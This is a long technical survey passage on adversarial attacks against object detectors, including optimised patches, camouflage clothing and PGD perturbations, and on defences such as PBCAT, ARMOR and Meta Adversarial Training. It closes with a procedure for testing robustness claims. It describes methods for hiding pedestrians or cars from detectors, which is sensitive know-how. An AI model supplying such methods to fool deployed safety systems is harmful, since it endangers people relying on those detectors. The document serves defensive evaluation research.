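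APGD, one part of AutoAttack, already works on detectors. It is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, so testers do not have to guess a good one. *Fluently Lying* used ordinary PGD for its main tests, with ten steps that were each a quarter of the perturbation budget, then checked the results with up to 100 steps and with APGD. To reduce computation, it used 1,000 COCO images and compared them with the full set of 5,000 to make sure the estimates were stable. Running the same checks with more steps and APGD on the robust-backbone detectors would show whether 20 steps were enough.

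## Do the gains hold against adversarial patches?

Li and colleagues attacked their detectors only with faint perturbations over the whole image. *PBCAT* reports that one of these detectors kept some robustness against patches and patterned clothing, and that a detector also trained on patches did much better. But results for other types of detector are less consistent, and some published patch tests used patterns made for a different model.

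### A small area and a single pattern

A patch can change pixel values by up to 255, but only in a small region. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, attacked a traffic-light detector with a 64 × 64 pixel patch in 1280 × 704 images, or 0.45 per cent of the area. The largest change such a patch can make averages about 1.2 levels per pixel value over the whole image, less than a third of the budget of 4 in Li and colleagues' COCO tests. The patch still cut the undefended detector's mAP from 0.41 to 0.09.

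The attacker usually wants one pattern that works in many scenes. Metzen and colleagues write this goal as:

$$\max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\left[L(\theta, F(x,\xi,r), y)\right]$$

F pastes the patch ξ into image x, and r stands for random choices such as the patch's position. The maximum is outside the average, so one patch has to work for all images, whereas whole-image adversarial training puts the maximum inside and gives each image its own perturbation. A shared patch can't do more damage on average than patches tailored to each image, but finding it takes a lot of compute, because the attacker must average over many images and the best pattern changes whenever the detector's weights do.

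For a patch meant for printing, the average also covers simulated viewing conditions. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, for example, varies the patch's colours and perspective, rotates it by up to 30 degrees, and scales it to between 0.3 and 0.6 of the shorter side of a person's bounding box.

### Patches made for another detector

A transfer attack, which reuses a patch made for the undefended detector on the defended one, avoids a long optimisation but can be very weak. Patches made for an undefended Faster R-CNN by two methods, T-SEA and NatPatch, cut its AP50 on photographs of people to 31.7 and 54.4, respectively. The same patches left the PBCAT-trained version at 90.9 and 86.3, close to its clean score of 95.4. AdvPatch, optimised against the PBCAT-trained detector itself, lowered its AP50 to 77.6.

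Those figures come from different attack methods. A fairer comparison uses AdvPatch throughout and changes only the detector the patch was made for. The table gives the AP50 that *PBCAT* reports for three PBCAT-trained detectors.

| Patch made for | Faster R-CNN under attack | FCOS under attack | DN-DETR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.6 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| FCOS | 80.7 | 58.0 | 59.9 |
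| DN-DETR | 83.1 | 79.3 | 56.3 |

Each detector did worst against the patch made for it. The difference is largest for FCOS, which would seem to have an AP50 of about 80 under attack if the tester used only patches made for the other two detectors.

Defences other than adversarial training have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences under 13 patch attacks and finds that adaptive attacks can largely bypass them. Defences with random or complex components held up relatively well. But Athalye and colleagues showed that random components also make gradients less useful to the attacker, so part of this advantage may come from making effective patches harder to find.

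### New patches after each round of training

Even a patch made for the defended detector tests only one round of attack and retraining. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* alternates between attacking and retraining YOLOv10 for five rounds, using patches that hide people from the detector. During training on COCO, each person had a 25 per cent chance of carrying a patch.

Any object stuck on a person hides part of them, so the researchers also tested plain grey squares. The undefended detector's AP for people, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds, fell from 0.59 on clean images to 0.52 with grey squares. The researchers then measured how much further AP fell when they replaced the squares with optimised patches, using four patches per round that they had kept out of training.

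With one new training patch per round, every trained detector withstood the first round's patches better than the undefended detector did. But patches from later rounds did more damage on average than first-round ones. Over all combinations of patch and detector, the additional loss averaged 0.10 and reached 0.16. Only half of the people in the test images carried a patch, so detection of the people with patches probably suffered more than the average indicates.

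Results improved with three new patches per round, but a detector trained on one round's patches did worse against the previous round's patches than the previous detector had. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this. Clean AP never fell below 0.58. It dropped much less than it usually does with whole-image training, perhaps because most people in the training images carried no patch.

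### Meta Adversarial Training

Metzen and colleagues had already tried to keep the patches up to date during training without rebuilding them from scratch at every step. Their method, Meta Adversarial Training, stores a set of patches, ten in the traffic-light experiment. For each training image, it takes one stored patch, improves it with three attack steps against the current weights, and trains the detector on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one, so the next attack starts from a better patch.

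The YOLOv3 detector trained with the defence reached 0.35 mAP under patches optimised against it, compared with 0.09 without the defence. Its mAP under attack rose to 0.38 when the stored patches started as crops of real images instead of noise. Clean mAP stayed at 0.41. With only one stored patch and one attack step, mAP under attack was 0.17, which suggests that the variety of patches and the extra steps both matter. The attack hurt the undefended detector mostly by causing false traffic-light detections, since recall fell only from 0.47 to 0.37.

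Their experiments on small photographs also show how an incomplete patch test can overstate robustness. A classifier trained with an older method, which keeps a single patch and updates it once per step, had 41 per cent accuracy under patches the attacker optimised from random noise. When the attacker started from a piece of a real image instead, accuracy fell to 9 per cent. The classifier trained with the new method kept at least 53 per cent accuracy under all four attacks they tried.

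### PBCAT, step by step

PBCAT starts from Li and colleagues' recipe, with a robust backbone and free adversarial training, and adds patches to the whole-image perturbation. If δ_g is the whole-image perturbation, δ_p the patch perturbation, and M a mask that is 1 where the patch applies and 0 elsewhere, the training image is:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + M\odot\delta_p + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty\le 64, \quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le 4$$

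For Faster R-CNN, one turn of training runs as follows:

1. As in free training, compute both gradients in one backward pass and update the weights.
2. Move δ_g by 4 levels and δ_p by 8 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then clip each to its limit.
3. For each object, decide with a probability of 50 per cent whether it gets a patch. If so, choose a random position near the centre of its box.
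4. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the 32 where the gradient is largest. These squares form the mask M.
5. Add both perturbations to the image and return to line 1, until the batch has had eight turns.

Each side of the patch is about 0.28 times the box's diagonal. For an object of 300 × 400 pixels, that is 141 pixels, and the squares that remain after line 4 cover about 8 per cent of the box. Random placement matters because the detector could use a patch in a fixed position to locate the edges of the box. Leaving half of the objects without a patch helps preserve accuracy on ordinary objects.

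*PBCAT* calculates that older methods of patch training, which were mostly developed for classifiers, would be far too slow for detectors. One method tries t positions for each patch and then takes k attack steps, so an image with n objects would need n × (t + k) passes through the network. With seven objects, ten positions and ten steps, that is 140 passes, whereas PBCAT needs one. But the calculation treats the objects separately. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so a better implementation could probably update all seven patches at once.

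On eight GPUs, training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours with PBCAT, compared with 34 hours with Li and colleagues' recipe. FCOS took 38 hours compared with 26, and DN-DETR took 48 compared with 32. Much of the extra time went into choosing patch positions, which ran on the CPU.

### Attacks made for the trained detector

*PBCAT* tests Faster R-CNN with three attacks that hide people. AdvPatch is a square pattern, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the person's clothes, AdvTexture with a repeating pattern and AdvCaT with one that resembles camouflage. For the two clothing attacks, the researchers rendered a three-dimensional person in front of photographed backgrounds, using 376 backgrounds to optimise the pattern and another 130 to test it. They optimised the attacks separately for each defence.

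The table gives AP50. Jedi masks regions that look like patches, and FNC limits unusually strong features inside the network. Neither uses adversarial training. "Whole-image training" refers to the Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues released.

| Defence | Clean, photographs | AdvPatch | Clean, rendered | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| FNC | 96.8 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
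| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Whole-image training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT scores an AP50 of 60.2 under AdvTexture, 29.7 points above the best earlier defence, whole-image training. It leads by 16.8 points under AdvCaT and by 13.2 under AdvPatch, where Jedi comes second. None of the ten defences without adversarial training in the comparison scored above 6.0 against either clothing pattern, AdvTexture or AdvCaT.

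Clean AP fell only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4, but the test covered only finding people in fairly easy photographs. Whole-image training lost even less on that test, 0.3 points, yet the same recipe lowered the clean AP50 of Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN by 12.9 points over all 80 COCO classes. A developer who needs a general detector should expect a larger loss than on these photographs.

PBCAT's advantage was also smaller on COCO. The researchers placed a square patch on every object and optimised it for each image with 200 steps of PGD. AP50 was 18.4 without a defence, 30.7 with whole-image training and 37.8 with PBCAT.

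These are white-box attacks on the finished detector, so the gains do not depend on outdated patches. But the exact size of the gains is uncertain. AP50 under AdvTexture was 60.2 when PBCAT kept 50 per cent of the small squares, but 43.7 at 30 per cent and 19.0 at 70 per cent. Such large differences could mean that the method is very sensitive to its settings, or that AdvTexture finds an effective pattern in only some runs. The paper also gives two values, 60.2 and 63.3, for what seems to be the same detector and attack. The researchers compared settings on the same attacks they used for the main results, so the chosen setting may look better than it would against new attacks.

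The attacks used their original settings, which other researchers had developed against undefended detectors. A stronger attack might do more damage. One example could be the patch that Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, which lowers confidence, shifts the boxes and interferes with NMS at the same time. They combined these effects because they found that when an attack targets one part of a detector, the other parts can often compensate. They did not test the patch on PBCAT.

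A further test used four videos of people in real printed clothing, and the PBCAT detector found the people in most frames. The videos came from the developers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, who had made the clothes before PBCAT existed, so this was a transfer test, unlike the tests with rendered clothes.

### ARMOR's random patches

*ARMOR* (August 2026) trains with random patches instead of optimised ones. Its main experiment uses a fixed camera above a street, with 780 training images and 63 test images, and an attacker who puts a patch on the roof of their car to hide it. The training has three phases. The first is ordinary fine-tuning of a YOLOv3 detector that already recognises cars from above. The second blacks out everything outside the cars' boxes and puts a patch of random pixels on each car. The third mixes these images with the original ones, so that the detector does not simply learn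 to report anything that isn't black.

The table compares versions of the detector on clean images, under a patch made for the undefended detector (transfer), and under one made for the version being tested (defence-aware). Each cell gives the average confidence for the real cars, then AP.

| Training | Clean | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.14 / 0.95 |
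| With random patches | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.25 / 0.92 |
| With random patches and masked backgrounds | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.30 |
| All three phases (ARMOR) | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.97 |

The results show why the paper reports both AP and average confidence. Under the defence-aware patch, fine-tuning alone has an AP of 0.95, almost the same as ARMOR's 0.97. But its average confidence is only 0.14, so a system with the usual threshold of 0.5 would miss most of the cars. With masked backgrounds but no final phase, average confidence is higher, at 0.59, but AP is only 0.30 because the detector reports many cars that aren't there.

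Random patches alone raise confidence under the defence-aware patch from 0.14 to 0.25, and masking the backgrounds raises it to 0.59. Most of ARMOR's robustness therefore comes from the masking, which may work less well for detectors that need the surroundings to recognise an object.

The researchers changed the attack in five ways, one at a time, and found stronger patches than the defence-aware one above. The most effective change was to start the optimisation from random pixels instead of the transfer patch, which lowered ARMOR's average confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, slightly below the usual threshold. They report no attack that combines the successful changes, so the worst-case confidence may be lower. In a second setting, a drone above a car park, ARMOR's confidence was 0.73 under the transfer patch and 0.71 under the defence-aware one, compared with 0.55 and 0.43 for fine-tuning alone.

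ARMOR's developers also tried adversarial fine-tuning, partly based on Zhang and Wang's method. They describe the results as unstable and poor in every setting but give no figures. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether random patches are better than well-tuned adversarial training. The fine-tuning may have done poorly because 780 images are too few for it.

For the physical test, they printed the transfer patch and stuck it on the roof of a car. Average confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR, 0.38 with fine-tuning alone and 0.01 without either. To test motion blur safely, they used palm-sized model cars. ARMOR's confidence was 0.59 with the printed patch but only 0.65 on clean images, where fine-tuning alone reached 0.95. They did not print a defence-aware patch, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.48 was not tested physically.

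### Weather, distance and viewing angle

Viewing conditions can weaken a patch as much as a defence does. To study these conditions, *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan et al., 2024) put 23 published physical attacks into the CARLA driving simulator and ran 48 detectors on the images. It showed most of the attacks in the same 7,200 views, which combined ten kinds of weather with different distances, camera angles and locations. Nobody could photograph two patterns outdoors in exactly the same light and position.

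Attack success here means the relative drop in recall. Most attacks on people had success rates below 20 per cent, and a few had negative rates, meaning that detectors found people in the adversarial pattern more easily than people without it. The detectors had only standard training, so the low rates are not the result of a defence. They are partly a result of transfer, because earlier papers had optimised the patterns for other models.

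Several attacks on YOLOv7 also became more effective when Lian and colleagues left out rain, snow, fog, night and distant views. Unless both detectors are tested on the same scenes, a trained detector could therefore seem more robust than an undefended one because it was tested in fog and the other in sunshine.

The benchmark also includes cars with random patterns. ATSS, a one-stage detector, had a vehicle recall of 97.3 per cent on clean images, 80.8 per cent with a random pattern and 51.8 per cent with ACTIVE, one of the strongest attacks. The random pattern, which nobody had optimised, therefore reduced recall by more than a third as much as ACTIVE did.

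### From whole-image perturbations to patches and back

In the Faster R-CNN tests, whole-image training gave considerable protection against patches not used in training. The results for other detectors in *PBCAT* are mixed. The table shows AP50, and the first results column is for square patches on COCO.

| Detector | Training | Square patches, COCO | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
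| FCOS | Standard | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Whole-image | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Standard | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Whole-image | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Whole-image training did not make DN-DETR more robust to the clothing patterns. For FCOS, it lowered AP50 under AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9. The most likely explanation is that AdvPatch failed to find a strong patch for the undefended FCOS, since that detector has no robustness against AdvTexture. If so, the attack may also have been too weak against the PBCAT-trained FCOS, which scores only 4.1 points higher than the undefended one.

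PBCAT improves on whole-image training in every column, but only by about one point against the square patches on COCO. All the large gains are in detecting people.

Training on patches alone does not reliably protect a detector against patch attacks. When the researchers removed the whole-image perturbation from PBCAT and used complete square patches, Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3, and under 2 against the clothing patterns. Restoring the whole-image perturbation raised AP50 under AdvPatch to 72.8. The researchers suggest that this perturbation helps because it covers every place where a patch might later appear, without destroying the object as a large, strong patch would.

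Patch training did help in the experiments with traffic lights and YOLOv10, where the detector trained on patches optimised over many images. PBCAT's training patches can change a pixel value by at most 64 levels, so on their own they may have been too weak to prepare a detector for a full-strength patch. The results may also depend on how closely the attack resembles the training patches. *IPG* warns that patch training tends to protect only against the shapes and positions used in training.

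There is less evidence on whether detectors trained against patches also resist whole-image attacks, because *PBCAT* reports no such attack on its detectors. Their training included perturbations with a budget of 4, so they should keep some of this robustness. Running Li and colleagues' 20-step attack on them would measure how much. Under the classification version of that attack, Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 scored 25.5 on COCO. A clearly lower score for PBCAT would mean that it gave up some robustness to whole-image perturbations to gain its protection against patches.

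## How can an evaluation tell robustness from a weak attack?

A failed attack proves little on its own, because a better one might succeed. An evaluator has to try to break the detector and then check that the attacks were strong enough. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected such checks for classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, when researchers were quickly breaking most new defences. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack later automated some of them. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences do not pass them all.

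The procedure below adapts these checks to detectors, whose loss has several parts and whose AP depends on the whole test set.

### Step 1: say what the attacker wants, knows and may change

Developers who claim robustness need to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. Otherwise nobody can test the claim, because the developers could dismiss any successful attack as outside it. For a detector, the attacker's goal might be to hide pedestrians, change labels or create false boxes.

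The evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle and keep only the key secret. A detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

The evaluator should measure the perturbation budget on the finished image, at the resolution the detector receives, because attacks apply ε in different ways and resizing can remove most of an attack's effect. The evaluator should also measure clean AP for both the defended and the undefended detector. Both values are needed to calculate the break-even ASR, below which the defended detector finds more objects under attack than the undefended one.

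### Step 2: attack the finished detector

The evaluator recomputes every attack on the final weights, because images made for an earlier model are only transfer attacks. Each attack uses gradients through the whole system, including any image preprocessing.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks detectors that combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. On YOLOv8, a patch made for that detector had a success rate of 88.9 per cent, and a patch made for another detector, COMO, had a success rate of 78.4 per cent. In a separate test of defences, adversarial training reduced the success rate on YOLOv8 from 78.4 to 52.1 per cent. The rate without a defence is the same as the COMO patch's, so the trained detector may have been tested only against a patch made for another detector. If so, a patch made for the trained detector would probably have a success rate above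 52.1 per cent.

The evaluator should also consider how the defence might be stopping the attack, and design a new attack that targets that mechanism. For RobustDet, for example, the new attack should fool the discriminator as well as the detector. Plain adversarial training adds no such component, so adapting the attack mostly means choosing the right loss and search settings.

### Step 3: attack each loss, then all of them together

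An evaluation needs separate attacks on the detector's classification loss, localisation loss and, if it has one, objectness loss, as well as a joint attack on all of them. The joint attack can miss damaging images when the gradients of the losses cancel out, and an attack on a single loss may not target the detector's weakest part.

The classification attack did the most damage in many tests on Pascal VOC and COCO, but Lébé and colleagues found the opposite on LARD, where the detector has to find a runway in flight simulator images. The table shows AP50 for FCOS and for LipFCOS, which applies LipSSD's design to FCOS.

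| Detector | Clean | Classification PGD | Localisation PGD | TOG, false objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 |

LipFCOS seems almost immune to the attack that creates false objects, but loses more than half of its AP50 when the attack targets localisation. One likely reason is that most of these images contain a single small runway, so a small box error is enough to miss the IoU threshold.

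An attack's strength also depends on the attacker's goal. In *DetectSec*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2022) built a test platform with 13 attacks, 13 defences and 18 detectors. They found that targeted attacks were stronger than untargeted ones against two-stage detectors, and they list this as a difference from image classification. Running only untargeted attacks could therefore overestimate the robustness of a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN.

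An evaluation should include at least one attack that differs from the one used in training, because a model can overfit to its training attack. Two versions of PGD that differ only in their starting point do not count as different attacks.

### Step 4: tune the search until attacked AP stops falling

The evaluator first tries several step sizes, from about a tenth of the perturbation budget to all of it, and keeps the most damaging one. The evaluator then increases the number of steps. If AP50 is 25 after 20 steps, 22 after 40 and 21.8 after 80, the search has nearly converged, and a 20-step test would have overstated AP50 under attack by about three points. Finally, the evaluator runs the attack from several random points within the budget and keeps the version of each image with the highest loss, in case one starting point leads to a poor local maximum.

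Searching over four step sizes and three losses, at 20 steps each, requires about 1.2 million forward and backward passes on the 4,952 VOC test images. Tuning the attack on a random subset, then running only the best settings on the full set, takes less computation. Lébé and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000 of LARD's roughly 52,000 test images for all their attacks.

An attack can also be weak because of its code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) write that unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets can make models seem more robust than they are. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the best known result under the same conditions. The ranking helps an evaluator choose an implementation, but the evaluator still has to tune the attack on the detector.

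A better search does not always produce a lower AP, because the attack optimises a loss instead of AP. *Fluently Lying* attacked EMS-YOLO, a detector made of spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses. The attack worked by lowering the sum of the detector's confidence scores. Ten steps of PGD removed only 29 per cent of the detections but cut mAP from 0.528 to 0.042. With 100 steps of APGD, the attack removed 89 per cent, yet mAP was slightly higher, at 0.056.

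The longer search lowered AP less but removed more detections, as it was meant to, so the gradients were evidently useful. A stronger attack that does less damage can be a sign of gradient masking, but here the loss was a poor substitute for AP. An evaluator should record both the loss and AP, and report the lowest AP from any setting.

Small changes in AP may also be noise. Clean mAP in these experiments varied by up to 0.03 between runs, because some GPU operations do not give exactly the same result each time.

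### Step 5: raise ε until AP approaches zero

With a perturbation budget ε of 128, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, leaving nothing for a detector to find. A working attack must therefore be able to bring AP close to zero at that budget, and it usually does so at a much smaller one. If attacked AP levels off at 30 however large ε becomes, the attack's search is failing. AP also should not rise noticeably with ε, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

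Testing several budgets also makes comparisons between detectors fairer. Lébé and colleagues used the KITTI driving images to compare LipSSD with SLipSSD, a version with looser limits on its layers. The budgets are on the same scale as in their Pascal VOC tests.

| Detector | Clean AP50 | Vanishing attack, budget 1 | Vanishing attack, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 43.2 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 64.9 |

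SLipSSD is slightly ahead at the smaller budget because its clean AP50 is higher, but LipSSD leads by more than 21 points at the larger one. An evaluator who tested only at the smaller budget would have chosen the less robust detector.

### Controls

The same attack should bring the undefended detector's AP close to zero. If it does not, the attack is too weak to be much of a test of the defended detector. The re-test of RobustDet showed that passing this check is not enough to show that the attack is strong.

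Comparing PGD with random noise of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from PGD's search. The evaluator randomly adds or subtracts ε at each pixel value and measures AP. If PGD does no more damage than this noise, its search is ineffective. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. On the VOC test set, that would take almost 50 million runs of the detector, so a small sample of images is more practical.

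Random noise cannot replace the attack, because it hardly ever hits a rare weakness. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

For a patch, the equivalent control is an ordinary object or a random pattern of the same size. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tests printed patches on models that label every pixel of an aerial image, and compares each model's result with its result for a control of the same size. This separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene.

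Fine-tuning a detector on clean images shows what the extra training achieves without any attacked images. This control should use the same photographs, number of epochs and learning rate as the adversarial training. In tests by Winter and colleagues, clean fine-tuning alone produced more than half of YOLOv3's apparent gain against one attack.

Transfer attacks should do less damage than a well-run white-box attack. The best source for a transfer attack is a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same architecture after standard training. The comparison is valid only between attacks on the same target. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, the patch made for YOLOv8 succeeded more often on another detector, C2Former (90.6 per cent), than on YOLOv8 itself (88.9 per cent). The patch made for C2Former did slightly better still on that detector, at 91.3 per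 cent, so the higher transfer rate reflects an easier target rather than masking.

A gradient-free attack is another way to check for misleading gradients. SPSA, for example, makes small random changes to the pixels and uses the resulting losses to estimate how to change the image. It needs many more runs of the detector than PGD and should usually do less damage. If it does more, PGD's gradients are probably misleading. The check is less reliable for defences with random components, because the randomness can make gradient-free attacks fail too.

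### One detector, four results

Suppose an adversarially trained detector has an AP50 of 60 on clean images. A white-box attack with ε = 8 and ten steps of size 8 lowers it to 42. Adversarial images computed on the undefended detector with the same budget lower it to 35. Repeating the white-box attack with 100 steps of size 1 lowers it to 12.

The detector's AP50 falls from 60 on clean images to 42 under the white-box attack, or 70 per cent of the clean score, and to 35 on transferred images. The transferred images stay within the same budget, so an attacker with full access could also have used them. The white-box attack therefore missed damaging images, and its score of 42 overstates the detector's robustness. These scores don't show whether the gradients or the settings were at fault.

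White-box AP50 fell from 42 to 12 with the same budget and detector, so the 30-point difference came from a weak search, not from robustness. Smaller steps worked with the same kind of gradient, so the gradients must have been at least partly useful. White-box AP50 is now 23 points below the transfer result, as it should be.

If the undefended detector scores 1 under the final attack, training has raised attacked AP50 by 11 points, not the 41 that the original white-box test would suggest. The trained detector's score of 12 is an upper limit on its worst-case AP50. Before publishing that score, the developers should double the number of attack steps, add random starts and attack the other losses.

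The transfer control might also have missed the problem. If those images had left AP50 at 50, the original AP50 of 42 would have looked sound, even though the stronger attack would still have lowered it to 12.

### Why attacks are harder to combine

As in AutoAttack, an evaluator can count a classifier as right on an image only if it is right under every attack. Let cᵢ(a) be 1 if the classifier is right on image i under attack a, and 0 otherwise. For n images:

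$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a} c_i(a)\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(a)$$

The left side is accuracy under the best attack for each image, and the right side is accuracy under the best single attack. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 70. Accuracy is 60 per cent under either attack alone, but 30 per cent when the best attack is chosen for each image.

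AP pools the boxes from all images, so the most damaging attack on one image may not lower AP the most over the whole test set.

Suppose the test set has two photographs, the first of one car and the second of three. The detector finds all three cars in the second with scores between 0.7 and 0.8. The evaluator has two attacks on the first photograph. One hides the car, and the other leaves it detected with a score of 0.6 but adds two false boxes with scores above 0.9.

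| Attack on the photograph with one car | AP on that photograph | AP on both photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the car | 0 | 0.75 |
| Adds two false boxes | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Hiding the car is the stronger attack if we score only the one photograph, but the false boxes do more damage if we score both, because they also rank above the three correct detections in the other photograph.

An evaluator can't try every way of assigning one attack to each image, because with three attacks and 4,952 images the number of combinations has more than 2,300 digits. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for choosing each image's attack, such as the highest loss, the fewest objects found or the lowest precision. *Fluently Lying* uses precision to analyze single images because it treats mAP as undefined for one image.

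No rule for choosing each image's attack guarantees the lowest AP, but the evaluator can safely try several. Every resulting set of images stays within the budget, so the lowest AP among them is a valid upper limit on worst-case AP. The evaluator can then try to lower AP further by swapping the attack on one image at a time and keeping each swap that lowers it.

Recall at a fixed confidence threshold is easier to combine across attacks than AP. The numbers of objects found in each image add up, so choosing, for each image, the attack that leaves the fewest correct detections gives the lowest total recall possible with those attacks. The same applies to the classification success ratio, which counts objects that the detector both locates and names correctly. Either measure is useful alongside AP, though neither counts false boxes.

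### Reading the results

The table compares an adversarially trained detector with the undefended one under the same type of attack. ASR is the share of objects detected without the attack that the detector misses under it, so the readings apply to vanishing attacks.

| Clean AP | Attacked AP | ASR | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly lower | Much higher | Lower | Real robustness, if the attack was strong | More steps, other losses, larger ε |
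| Much lower | Same or lower | Lower | The detector finds fewer objects in the first place | Compare ASR with the break-even value |
| About the same | Almost equal to clean AP | Near zero | The attack is outdated or failing | Recompute it on the trained detector, then raise ε |
| Lower | Higher under white-box attack, lower under transfer attack | Same pattern | Misleading gradients or poor search settings | Smaller steps and a gradient-free attack |
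| About the same | About the same | Lower | Fewer objects vanish, but false boxes or poor ranking offset the gain | Count false boxes and try several confidence thresholds |
| About the same | Higher | About the same | Fewer false boxes or a better ranking, but objects still vanish | Measure recall at the threshold used in practice |
| Same or higher | Higher, but no higher than after clean fine-tuning | Lower, but no lower than after clean fine-tuning | The extra training data helped, not the attacked images | Repeat both kinds of training with new random seeds |

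These readings are starting points for further tests. Two faults can occur together. For example, a detector may lose much of its clean AP while the evaluator uses outdated attack images.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the attack and see how close it came to its limit. A paper should therefore give:

- clean AP, attacked AP, and recall and false boxes per image at a stated confidence threshold, for the trained detector, the undefended one and the one fine-tuned on clean images
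- the attacker's goal and, for every ASR, the definition of a success, the denominator and the thresholds for confidence and IoU
- the loss, budget, step size, number of steps and number of random starts for each attack
- the exact model and weights on which the researchers computed the attack
- curves of attacked AP against ε and against the number of steps
- the results of the noise, transfer and gradient-free controls
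- the number of test images and the variation between training runs
- the code and trained weights.

Some recent papers do parts of this. *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which attacks transformer-based detectors, lists each attack's budget and number of steps next to the resulting mAP. It also separates attacks computed on the target from those computed on a substitute.

An evaluation should define attack success rate (ASR). *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025), for example, uses the term for the relative drop in precision rather than a share of objects or images. Evaluations of patch defences should also report the attacked object's average precision (AP). *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that this AP reflected the quality of a defence better than the more common measure, how accurately the defence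 finds the patch.

Publishing the weights saves other researchers a lot of work. When Athalye and his co-authors tested the defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Retrained models may also differ from the originals, which makes any disagreement between results harder to explain.

### Certified detection

Attacks can lower the estimate of a detector's worst-case performance, but they cannot show how much further a stronger attack might lower it. A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no perturbation within a certain budget can push performance below a given limit.

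Median smoothing, which Chiang, Curry and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Detection as Regression*, is one way to obtain robustness guarantees for detectors. Lébé and colleagues say it covers both box coordinates and classes. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median of each output. It needs a fixed rule for matching boxes between copies so that it compares the same box each time.

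The guarantee works as follows for a single number f, such as the position of a box's left edge. Let G be normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and let q_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the results f(x + G) fall. For any perturbation δ whose size (the square root of the summed squares) is at most r:

$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\operatorname{median}\, f(x+\delta+G)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

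An attacker who adds δ to the image only moves the centre of the noise. If the centre moves by half a standard deviation, an outcome that had a 50 per cent probability will still have a probability between 31 and 69 per cent (Φ(−0.5) and Φ(0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). The median on the attacked image must therefore lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the results on the clean image.

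Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels, and these percentiles bound each edge of the predicted box to within 10 pixels of its correct position. The worst possible box is then 80 × 80 pixels, with an IoU of 0.64. If the class is also guaranteed not to change, the object will count as found at an IoU threshold of 0.5 under any attack within the budget. A guarantee for AP is harder to obtain because it must also limit the number and ranking of false boxes.

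The method is slow. Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times for each smoothed detection, so a detector that normally handles 50 images per second would need 40 seconds per image. The program can only estimate the percentiles from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

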